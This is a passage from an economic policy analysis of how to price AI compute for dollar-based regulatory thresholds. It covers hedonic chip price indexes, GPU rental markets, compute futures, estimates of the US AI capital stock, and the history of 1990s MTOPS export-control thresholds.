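The regression on speed alone shows no fall in price after 2019, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Adding memory produces a fall and fits the data much better, so this second estimate is a more credible measure of what buyers got for their money. It is less useful for converting dollars into operations, because much of what buyers got was memory.

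Operations got cheaper even in the version in the top row, where a chip ten times as fast cost only about 4.5 times as much, so a buyer who moved to the faster chip paid 55% less per operation. A hedonic index tracks the price of a chip with fixed characteristics, while a threshold in dollars depends on the price of an operation on whatever chips developers use. In the earlier example, the index fell by 65%, but the price per rated operation fell by 53%. If the 2024 chip had had no extra memory and had cost $13,800, the index would not have moved, although each operation would have become 54% cheaper.

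Heim and Koessler cite a doubling time of 2.1 years for operations per dollar, which implies that the price per operation falls 28% a year. This figure and the 27% measure different things, so one does not confirm the other.

### The precedent of the mainframe

Economists had the same difficulty with early computers. In 1967 Gregory Chow related the monthly rents of mainframes to their memory size and speed, and found that the rent for a given performance had fallen by about 20% a year in the early 1960s. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, assumed until 1985 that computer prices never changed. It then adopted a hedonic index, which adjusts prices for differences in performance, developed with IBM. The usual alternative, which follows the price of each model while it is on sale, showed processor prices falling only about half as fast because it left out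 the improvements in new models.

Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, objected to the new index. He wanted to measure capital by its production cost, so a computer that did twice as much for the same cost would count as the same amount of capital, and the improvement as an advance in knowledge. The choice of base year was also a problem, because statisticians valued all later computers at the high prices of 1982, which gave computers an ever larger weight in measured growth. In 1996 the Bureau switched to weights that it updates every year. Robinson had raised the same base-year problem about deflated values in general.

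The Cleveland index follows this tradition closely. It uses only newly launched chips, as Franklin Fisher and two co-authors recommended in a 1985 book on the government's antitrust case against IBM. Fisher had earlier worked out when different machines can be added together.

### Rents turned upwards

Most developers that rent chips pay by the hour, and rental prices also fell for several years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, put the range for one-year H100 contracts at $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint fell from $3.05 to $1.70. Many people expected prices to fall further as Nvidia delivered its next generation of chips, Blackwell, which costs less per operation.

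Instead, the midpoint rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for running models, especially software agents that work through many steps and generate a lot of text. Supply also tightened. Memory prices had risen to four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some operators then delayed or cancelled new data centres. By March it was almost impossible to rent an H100 or a B200 (a Blackwell chip) for any length of time, and some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier.

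Prices for immediate rental moved further. In an index that the company Ornn bases on completed transactions, the B200 price rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April (Tunguz 2026), and peaked at about $9.95 on 8 November. By the last week of November it had fallen to $9.07, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯 2026), a repost of a Chinese news agency's report. A B200 performs about 2.25 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so at 40% utilisation a run of 10^26 operations takes 30.9 million chip-hours. At Ornn's prices, that run would have cost $71 million in early March, $153 million in late April and $280 million in late November.

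The market may have turned again in the autumn. Ornn's price for the B300, a more expensive Blackwell chip, fell 24% from its mid-October peak. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Contract rents for the B300, and for systems built around it, fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts. SemiAnalysis attributed the drop to new supply, including about 300 megawatts of capacity that had lost its foreign tenants under new US export rules, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips were getting cheaper and rents for large clusters with fast connections were still rising steeply. Musk has an obvious interest in that being true, but separate prices for small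 and large clusters are plausible, because a large training run can't easily use scattered chips.

The price of at least one chip rose while others fell. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied rental price at $9.52 on 28 November, up 4.7% in a week.

### Why both findings can be true

The Cleveland index compares the launch prices of different chips, while rental series follow the price of using one chip over time. A new chip lowers the rent of an old one only if customers can get the new one. If B200s were freely available at $4.50 an hour, nobody with a job limited by arithmetic speed would pay more than $2 for an H100, because the B200 does 2.25 times the work. When every B200 is taken, the H100 rents for whatever the next customer will pay.

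*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked advertised prices at 75 providers. In November 2026, the median on-demand rate was $3.92 for the H100 and $7.99 for the newer B200. The B200 was therefore about 9% cheaper per rated operation, although both chips had become more expensive to rent that year.

The periods also differ. The hedonic index stops in 2024, before rents began to rise, and the increase in server prices suggests that the index might also have risen had it continued into 2026. Nobody can safely extend its 27% annual decline to the present. A legislator who used that rate in 2024 to forecast the cost of a training run in 2026 would have expected the cost to fall by almost half.

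Higher rents change what existing equipment is worth, as a change in the interest rate does. An owner who expects to rent out an H100 until 2028 will value it more than one who expects to scrap it in 2026.

### Why the trackers disagree

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same rated arithmetic speed. The table gives five hourly prices for using one in November 2026 and the cost of 10^26 operations at each price, again at 40% utilisation.

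| Price | Per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on-demand listing (Sarı) | $2.09 | $145 million |
| Median on-demand price (Sarı) | $4.61 | $320 million |
| SpaceX's asking price for about 50,000 chips from early 2027 | about $5.00 | $347 million |
| Ornn's transaction index | $6.53 | $453 million |
| Highest on-demand listing (Sarı) | $13.78 | $957 million |

The most expensive listing, from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, costs 6.6 times as much as the cheapest, from a small provider called Beam. Large cloud companies usually charge more than marketplaces or "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The listings also differ in the number of chips, the networking between them and the other equipment included in the price.

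Rental prices also depend on the terms. On-demand customers pay a fixed hourly rate and can leave at any time. Spot customers pay less, but the provider can take the chips back at short notice. Sarı found that spot rates were about 46% below on-demand rates for the same chip at the same provider. Traders also use "spot" for any immediate rental, as opposed to a contract for later delivery. Contract customers commit for months or years, often pay part of the rent in advance, and negotiate in private.

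On-demand prices lag the market because providers leave them unchanged for long periods and then move them in one step. When demand rises, the chips sell out before the price changes, so an advertised price may not be available to anyone. In early November, Sarı could confirm that chips were in stock for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings. This may be why Ornn's transaction price for the H200 was well above the median advertised price. For the H100 in October, however, EconoTimes reported a transaction index 22% below the advertised median, so no fixed correction can convert advertised prices into the prices buyers paid.

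How a publisher combines its price data can matter as much as where the data come from. Between October 2025 and March 2026, prices in SemiAnalysis' survey of one-year H100 contracts rose by 38%. Over the same months, the firm's composite H100 index, which mixes contract surveys with prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, fell slightly, from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite gives extra weight to the large cloud companies, whose prices are higher and probably move less. It also blends in survey results gradually and rejects sudden jumps.

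Some reported prices are unlikely to be what customers could typically get. In early March, Ornn's price for a B200 was $2.31 an hour, slightly below SemiAnalysis' contract price for an H100 that month, even though a B200 has more than twice the computing power. At about the same time, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. Ornn's price probably reflects a small number of deals.

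### Compute futures

A futures contract would need one of these prices as its reference. CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October 2026. Each contract covers one month's rent of one chip, and traders could buy or sell up to three years ahead. The exchange settles the contracts in cash, not computing time, using daily indexes from a start-up called Silicon Data. A month has about 730 hours, so an H100 contract bought at $2.74 an hour would cover about $2,000 of rent. If the index was $3.00 at settlement, the buyer would gain about $190 and the seller would lose the same amount.

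According to *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, Silicon Data collects prices from large and small cloud companies, data centres that house other companies' equipment, and private rentals. It combines them into one standard hourly price for each chip. The other trackers diverge at this step, so the contract price would depend heavily on Silicon Data's choices.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, has twice extended its review, and trading is unlikely to start before 2027. Its main concerns are that private contracts set most rents and that a few large suppliers could influence the index, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). Andrawes Bahou, who heads the start-up Compute Desk, told the CFTC that someone would probably manipulate any index built on short-term rentals, because there are few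 deals and it takes little money to move the price. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia University, added that related companies could trade with each other to create the appearance of demand. Computing also can't be stored, so traders can't correct an oddly low price by buying then and selling later, as they can with oil.

*CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, has questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product. His complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but it doesn't make the index any more reliable.

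### Could a law rely on any of these prices?

A law with a threshold in dollars could refer to a published price, but every series described here has a serious flaw for that purpose. Anyone with the data can recalculate the Cleveland index, but it ends in 2024, and new data could change its past values. The rental indexes are current, but private companies own them and can revise their methods. SemiAnalysis keeps the details of its composite confidential. It also helps arrange some of the deals it uses to check its survey, which gives it good information but would make a court uneasy.

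A larger problem is that these indexes reveal little about what the biggest developers pay. Leading AI companies mostly rent tens of thousands of chips under four- or five-year contracts, or own their chips. Sarı's index excludes negotiated contracts. SpaceX charged small customers around $15 an hour for Blackwell chips, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12. A law that applied the small customers' price would overstate the cost of a large developer's run by 25% or more.

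An approved futures contract would help somewhat, because the CFTC would supervise trading based on the index. But it would also give traders a reason to push the index up or down, and a developer just above a threshold would want it lower. The planned contracts cover only two chips, one of which Nvidia launched in 2022.

The law could instead count what each developer paid. An auditor can check invoices, and no index is necessary. But two developers that performed the same number of operations in the same month could have different duties because one signed its contract in October 2025 and the other a year later. Developers that own their chips would still have no rental bill.

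A regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by publishing an official price per operation once a year, averaged over the previous twelve months. Developers would know the price before they started training, and a brief shortage would have little effect on it. Dividing $100 million by that price would give a fixed number of operations for the year, so the threshold would in practice be an operations threshold that the regulator adjusts annually.

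## The US stock of AI compute measured in four ways

According to *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), the amount of AI computing in the United States grew by 145% in 2024 when measured by what it would cost to rent. It grew by 212% when measured by its rated speed in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match it), and by 2,290% when measured by its output after an adjustment for better models. Luduvice and Pinheiro used their price index to estimate a fourth quantity, the value of AI equipment as capital, which grew by about 85% a year between 2018 and 2024.

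| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending at imputed rents | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| H100-equivalents | 1.09 million | 3.41 million | 10.7 million |
| Spending per H100-equivalent | $33,900 | $26,500 | $20,500 |
| Growth in quality-adjusted output | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |
| Deflated capital stock (2019 dollars) | – | $625 billion | – |

The capital stock is a value at one date, while the other rows describe what chips did over a year. It is also based on data about company financing, so its level isn't comparable with theirs.

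### From electricity to rent

No official statistic records US spending on AI computing. The spending is spread across many industries, and companies such as Google and Meta run much of their AI on their own chips, so no customer pays a bill for it. Korinek and McKelvey therefore start from electricity. They take projections published in 2024 of how much power AI data centres would use, and divide that power among types of chip according to each type's power draw and its share of known clusters. This gives the hours each type ran. Multiplying those hours by an hourly rent gives spending, and multiplying them by rated speed gives the quantity of computing. Economists call this kind of estimate an imputed rent, and national accountants make the same calculation for people who own the house they live in.

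The result depends heavily on the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power draw of an H100 at about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. At that rate, 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 H100s, which would earn $1.2 billion a year if each rented for $2 an hour. The same power can run only 48,000 of Nvidia's GB200 Blackwell chips, but these have the combined rated speed of 121,000 H100s.

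Spending per H100-equivalent fell by 40% in two years, from $3.87 an hour to $2.34. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent of each type of chip constant, at the lowest contract rate available, so the whole fall comes from the shift to newer chips, which rent for less per operation.

Their spending series is therefore closer to a count of chip-hours, with each hour weighted by a fixed rent for that type of chip, than to nominal spending in the usual sense. The H100-equivalent series counts the same hours but weights them by rated speed.

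In SemiAnalysis' contract data, however, the H100's rent fell by 44% between the first half of 2023 and October 2025. If the rents of all chips had fallen that much, spending would have grown by about 82% a year instead of 144%. This correction is rough, since the newest chips had no rent in 2023, but it suggests that the published growth rate is too high. For 2026, assuming constant rents would instead make growth look too low.

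### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database adds up worldwide sales of chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, instead of using rents. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. The total was about 20 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million were in operation.

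Sales have grown quickly since. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips alone totaled 2 million H100-equivalents, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total capacity doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

Korinek and McKelvey checked their estimate against Epoch's sales data and report that the two agree after an adjustment for geography. The agreement looks loose, since their sales-based estimate has global spending growing by 291% in 2024, twice the rate of their US estimate. The levels are also hard to reconcile. Epoch estimates that the global stock tripled during 2025, so the average over the year was about 12 million H100-equivalents sold and perhaps 10 million in operation. If the US figure of 10.7 million is also an average for the year,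 as the implied rents suggest, it leaves nothing for the rest of the world. The electricity projections may have been too high, or Epoch's count may be too low because it omits some designers and older chips.

A count of chips also depends on prices. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales by dividing revenue by an estimated price per chip. AMD said it earned more than $5 billion from AI chips in 2024. Its main model sold for $10,000 to $15,000, so if it had sold nothing else, $5 billion would correspond to between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. In most of Epoch's 90% ranges, the upper end is about twice the lower end. The Nvidia estimates are more certain because Nvidia has disclosed some shipments directly.

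How companies compare can also depend on whether compute is measured by money or by capacity. Amazon pays around $4,000 for each of its own Trainium2 chips, by one estimate, while an H100 costs more than $20,000. A Trainium2 therefore counts as at most a fifth of an H100 by cost, but as two-thirds by rated speed. Anthropic, which uses many of these chips, reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, 68% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. Cheaper chips probably explain only part of the gap between these percentages. Anthropic may also have added most of its capacity late in the year, and Epoch AI's estimate relies on a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI wrote for investors.

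Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity in two ways, and the results agree fairly well. For the end of 2025, it estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents from the power supply of OpenAI's data centres, and 1.64 million from the company's spending and rental prices at the time. The gap was wider for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Spending is a total for the year, so converting it to capacity on 31 December requires a guess about how quickly the company grew during the year.

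Even an accurate count would measure only one kind of work. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Chips therefore don't meet Franklin Fisher's condition for adding up different machines.

### Adjusting for better models

Growth exceeds 2,000% a year only after Korinek and McKelvey adjust for model quality. They adjust separately for inference (running finished models) and for training and research.

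The inference estimate uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. It tracks the lowest price per token in each tier of models, with tiers set by test scores. These prices fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality each year. But models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, which reduces the gain to a factor of 16. Spending on inference grew 2.45-fold in 2024, so quality-adjusted inference grew about 39-fold (2.45 × 16).

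For training, the calculation starts with the physical amount of computing, which grew 3.12-fold in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given performance by roughly two-thirds a year. Adjusting for this raises the increase to about 8.8-fold.

The final figure is an average of the two growth rates, weighted by each activity's share of spending. There is almost no data on these shares, so Korinek and McKelvey assume half each. The average of 3,798% and 782% is the published 2,290%. The result would be about 1,690% if inference received 30% of the spending and about 2,890% if it received 70%.

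Measured growth also depends on the averaging formula. A simple average of growth rates uses the first year's prices as weights, so it has the same base-year problem as the early computer statistics. A Fisher index, which the US national accounts use, combines a calculation at the first year's prices with one at the second year's. For the same two components, it gives growth of about 1,750%. Korinek and McKelvey use a Fisher index themselves for a related measure, "AI GDP", which is the value of AI services and training minus the electricity and labour they use.

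AI GDP in 2025 was $251 billion at that year's prices and $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices. The second figure is roughly the output of the whole US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI output at 2023 prices. The figure is a correct result of the method, but it shows very little about how much better off anyone was.

The adjustment may also be inaccurate because the cheapest model in a tier may not be the one that most customers use, and a price fall could reflect thinner profit margins instead of better technology. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins stayed roughly constant. They also accept that test scores may not track economic value, since a user may run a very powerful model on a simple task, and they describe their figures as a measure of potential. As an upper bound, they calculate that US growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher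 in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed into final products.

The training half is more useful for thresholds. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, then a year after a model is trained with 10^25 operations, a developer can match it with about 3.3 × 10^24. A legislator who wanted to cover a fixed level of ability would have to lower an operations threshold at the same rate, and would need an estimate of algorithmic progress reliable enough to write into law.

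### Building a capital stock from investment

Luduvice and Pinheiro use the perpetual inventory method, which national statisticians also use for factories and roads. Each year they calculate

stock this year = (1 − depreciation rate) × stock last year + new investment

They set the stock to zero in 2012 and assume that 15.6% of it disappears each year, a rate from an earlier study of robots, AI and unemployment. They divide investment by their hedonic price index, which was 0.34 in 2024, so a dollar invested that year adds $2.94 to the stock. On this basis, the stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars. At 2024 prices, the same equipment would be worth about $213 billion (625 × 0.34).

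The investment data are the weakest part. They come from Stanford University's AI Index, which tracks money flowing into AI companies through private funding, share offerings, minority stakes and acquisitions. An acquisition can change who owns a company's chips without adding any, and a start-up may spend much of its funding on salaries. The data also leave out chips that a large company buys with its own profits. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so this omission could be very large. The first two problems overstate investment in compute and the third understates it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

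The depreciation rate is also uncertain, though it affects recent growth less than one might expect. If the stock grew at a steady rate between 2018 and 2024, it was worth about $336 billion in 2023. At 15.6% depreciation, $283 billion of this survived into 2024, so new investment must have been about $342 billion. At 30% depreciation, only $235 billion would have survived. The same investment would then have brought the 2024 stock to $577 billion, and growth that year would have been 72% instead of 86%.

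This calculation changes the depreciation rate for only one year. Applying 30% to earlier years would also shrink the 2023 stock. With steadily growing investment, the stock's growth rate would return to 86% and the 2024 stock would be about $548 billion, 12% below the original figure. The effect is small because most of the equipment is too new to have depreciated much. It would be much larger if investment stopped growing. At a constant $342 billion a year, the stock would eventually level off at $2.2 trillion with 15.6% depreciation and at $1.1 trillion with 30%.

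### How long does a chip last?

Companies make a similar assumption when they report profits. They spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, so a longer life means a smaller expense each year. From January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened that of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who had bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by lengthening the assumed lives of their equipment while buying chips with a product cycle of two to three years.

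The useful life a company assumes for its chips has a large effect on their reported value. A $30,000 chip that loses the same amount each year over a six-year life is worth $20,000 in the accounts after two years. With a three-year life, it is worth $10,000. A threshold based on the book value of equipment would therefore let a company's accounting policy affect whether the law covers it.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating a loss of capacity and a loss of value as the same thing. An old chip can work as well as ever but lose value when a better one comes out. The Cleveland Fed estimates that 15.6% of capacity is lost each year and that the price of equivalent new capacity fell by an average of 27% a year. Together, these imply the equipment lost about 38% of its value each year (0.844 × 0.73 = 0.616). This supports Burry's view of values, even though the chips may run for six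 years or more.

The rise in rents for the four-year-old H100 in 2026 supports the companies' position. Suppose an owner expects to rent out an H100 for two more years and spends $0.70 an hour on running it. At the October 2025 contract rent of $1.70 an hour, the remaining net income is worth about $15,200 at 10% interest. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35, it is worth about $25,100. If the owner also keeps the chip for a third year because of the higher rent, the value rises to about $35,900.

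This revalues equipment that hasn't changed, as a price Wicksell effect does. The perpetual inventory method would not capture it, because that method fixes the depreciation rate in advance. But high rents during a shortage are weak evidence about how long chips will stay useful once supply catches up.

The dispute over chip lifetimes hardly affects a count of H100-equivalents. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, and calls their exact lifetimes "a matter of controversy". Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, chips more than three years old make up under 3% of all the capacity ever sold, so scrapping them all would barely change the total. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, their share would eventually reach about 30%, and retirements would greatly affect the count.

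### Income shares and the estimate of 0.89

To test whether AI replaces skilled workers, Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and a combination of college-educated labour and other equipment. Their estimate of 0.89 means that when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to that combination, firms use about 0.89% more AI relative to it. At an elasticity of 1, AI's share of spending would stay the same as its price fell, and above 1 it would rise as AI replaced skilled workers and their equipment. The estimate implies that AI is a mild complement to them, and Luduvice and Pinheiro conclude that the data give little support to the idea that AI broadly replaces skilled labour.

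Korinek and McKelvey use spending shares only as weights. In the Cleveland Fed estimate, income shares help determine the answer. Luduvice and Pinheiro choose the values that best satisfy 22 statistical conditions, which include matching labour's share of income and the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay. Some shares depend on the valuation of capital. No statistic records the income earned by buildings, for example, so they calculate it as

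(required rate of return + depreciation rate) × value of buildings ÷ total output

and take the required return from another study. A money value of capital and an assumed rate of return therefore enter before the estimation begins, which is the dependence Robinson objected to.

The estimate seems to depend heavily on the labour data. When Luduvice and Pinheiro dropped any one of the conditions specific to AI, the estimate hardly changed. When they dropped labour's share, the pay ratio or the level of output, it moved to the edge of the range they allowed. Felipe and McCombie would object that an accounting identity already links such shares to the value of capital. The identity alone doesn't explain the 0.89, which also depends on how input quantities change with input prices.

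For this estimate, Luduvice and Pinheiro measured AI capital with official figures for all computers and peripherals, because the series for the $625 billion stock is too short. The official figures include AI chips and servers but also ordinary office machines. The AI conditions apply only from 2013. Luduvice and Pinheiro use their hedonic index as an instrument, an outside variable that helps separate the effect of prices from other changes.

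A naive reading of their own figures for AI chips would suggest the opposite. Between 2018 and 2024 the quality-adjusted price fell by 85%. With an elasticity of 0.89 and nothing else changing, the stock would have grown about 5.4-fold relative to other inputs. It grew 42-fold, which would require an elasticity of about 2, far into the range where AI replaces skilled labour. This is not a serious estimate, because the stock started near zero and AI became much more useful over the same years. But any estimate of substitution has to separate the effects of cheaper AI from those of more useful AI, which is hard with only a decade of data.

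To test the result, Luduvice and Pinheiro started the AI conditions in 1995, 2000 or 2005, which gave estimates between 0.89 and 0.92. Re-estimating on reshuffled data gave a range of 0.76 to 0.95. None of the reshuffled runs ended at a value where AI is a substitute, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all began their search at values where AI is a complement. In a separate check that covered both possibilities, substitution fitted the data worse. All these tests used computers and peripherals as the measure of AI, so the 0.89 estimate is better evidence about computers in general than about the chips that train AI models.

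## US export controls on computers in the 1990s: a physical line that kept moving

For more than a decade, the US government decided whether a company needed a licence to export a computer largely by the machine's theoretical speed. That speed doesn't change with prices or interest rates, but officials still had to keep raising the threshold. In January 1996, companies could export computers that performed up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in China, India or Russia without a licence. By March 2002, the limit was 190,000 million.

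### How the rating worked

The official rating was composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The exporter calculated each processor's theoretical peak in operations per second, counting calculations with short numbers as well as long ones. A formula then combined the processors' figures into one rating for the whole computer. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives a rating of about 408 MTOPS for a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip. In 2002, a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors came close to 190,000 MTOPS, or about 5,900 per processor.

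CTP took little account of how fast data moved from memory to the processors or between them, so two computers with the same rating could take very different times to finish the same job. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security admitted other faults. Cheap processors had gained multimedia instructions that work on short numbers, and counting these overstated their scientific performance by up to a factor of two. From 1999, people proposed formulas that included the speed of memory and of the connections between processors. Officials rejected them because the terms were hard to define or because manufacturers would have had to disclose more confidential data.

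The rating also applied to one computer at a time, and a buyer could link many small ones into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the threshold for a single machine was 28,000. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". But officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, because without the manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

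### Between what is available and what weapons designers need

The 1996 thresholds drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995). They argued that a workable threshold must be above the performance of computers whose spread the government can't stop, and below the performance that sensitive military work requires. If the first level rises above the second, no threshold can meet both conditions.

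The first level depends on what Goodman and his colleagues called controllability. They judged it by a computer's power, size and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units were sold, and whether the maker sold them directly or through dealers. A manufacturer can keep track of a few dozen room-sized machines it installs itself, but not thousands of small ones sold through dealers. They expected a model to become uncontrollable after about two years on open sale, as the first owners replaced their machines and the maker lost track of the old ones. By their estimate, computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995, and those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American national security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above, so the usable range was already narrow.

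GAO accepted the study's account of technical trends but found no data behind its conclusions about controllability. For example, the number of units at which tracking became difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study did not calculate what enforcement would cost or examine how countries of concern would use the computers. GAO also found that these countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that foreign supply was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in open global markets. That is a fair point about small machines, since American ones could reach a forbidden buyer through dealers even if no foreign company made any. But it doesn't excuse the lack of data, which left the study with a sound framework and numbers that were largely guesses.

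### Six thresholds in six years

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer, and states that the US accused of supporting terrorism, in Tier 4, could buy almost none. The disputes were mostly about Tier 3, whose 50 countries included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The table gives the highest rating, in MTOPS, that a computer could have and still be exported to Tier 3 without a licence.

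| In force from | Civilian buyers | Military buyers | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Computers up to 7,000 would be widely available within two years |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from January 2000 | Computers up to 6,500 had become "uncontrollable" |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August 2000 | Computers up to 12,500 were widely available |
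| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Computers up to 28,000 were widely available |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Wide availability, including clusters of personal computers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Wide availability |

The 1996 rule was based both on availability and on the many strategic uses of computers at or above 10,000 MTOPS. The officials who wrote it wanted a policy that would work for 18 to 24 months, but it stayed in force for three and a half years. They could not explain to GAO why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study considered that exports of machines twice as fast could not be controlled.

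After 1999, the government reviewed the thresholds every six months, and some increases were predictable. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the threshold for the lower-risk countries of Tier 2 to 20,000 MTOPS and forecast another increase in six months, to between 32,000 and 36,000. The next rule, in the Federal Register (2000), set it at 33,000.

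Officials had set separate thresholds for civilian and military buyers because they assumed eight-processor computers were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), they concluded that this was no longer true, because buyers everywhere could get the processors, circuit boards and operating systems. Three months later they tripled the threshold. The bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cites the performance of clustered personal computers, so officials were now comparing a single machine with what a buyer could build by linking several computers.

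### Congress adds a waiting period

Soon after the 1996 rule, computers reached China and Russia without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Department of Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

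The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

The waiting period was long for such a fast-changing product. In August 2000, the President announced an increase in the notification level from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS, which took effect on 26 February 2001. By then he had announced the next increase, to 85,000. The waiting period had fallen to 60 days, so the new level took effect on 20 March, replacing the 28,000 level after only 22 days.

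The act also made it harder to change the unit, because it referred to composite theoretical performance by name. In July 2002, Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law.

### The case for 190,000

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the President's report on the last and largest increase in the threshold, which took effect that March (Federal Register, 2002). The President's report predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was doing so. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department had not done a formal study to check it.

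The report also contained little about military uses. In 2001, the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons program had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. Computers up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen the threshold based on the market and what the government could control. Under the test of Goodman and his colleagues, the threshold was now far above what sensitive work required and could protect very little.

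The State Department agreed that the report had gaps but said that clustering had made the computers impossible to control anyway. GAO responded by citing an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which found that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance machine. GAO's criticism of the evidence is convincing, but two years earlier it had called the controls ineffective because of clusters. A lower threshold would therefore probably have made foreign weapons work slower and less convenient without preventing it.

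### A new unit in 2006

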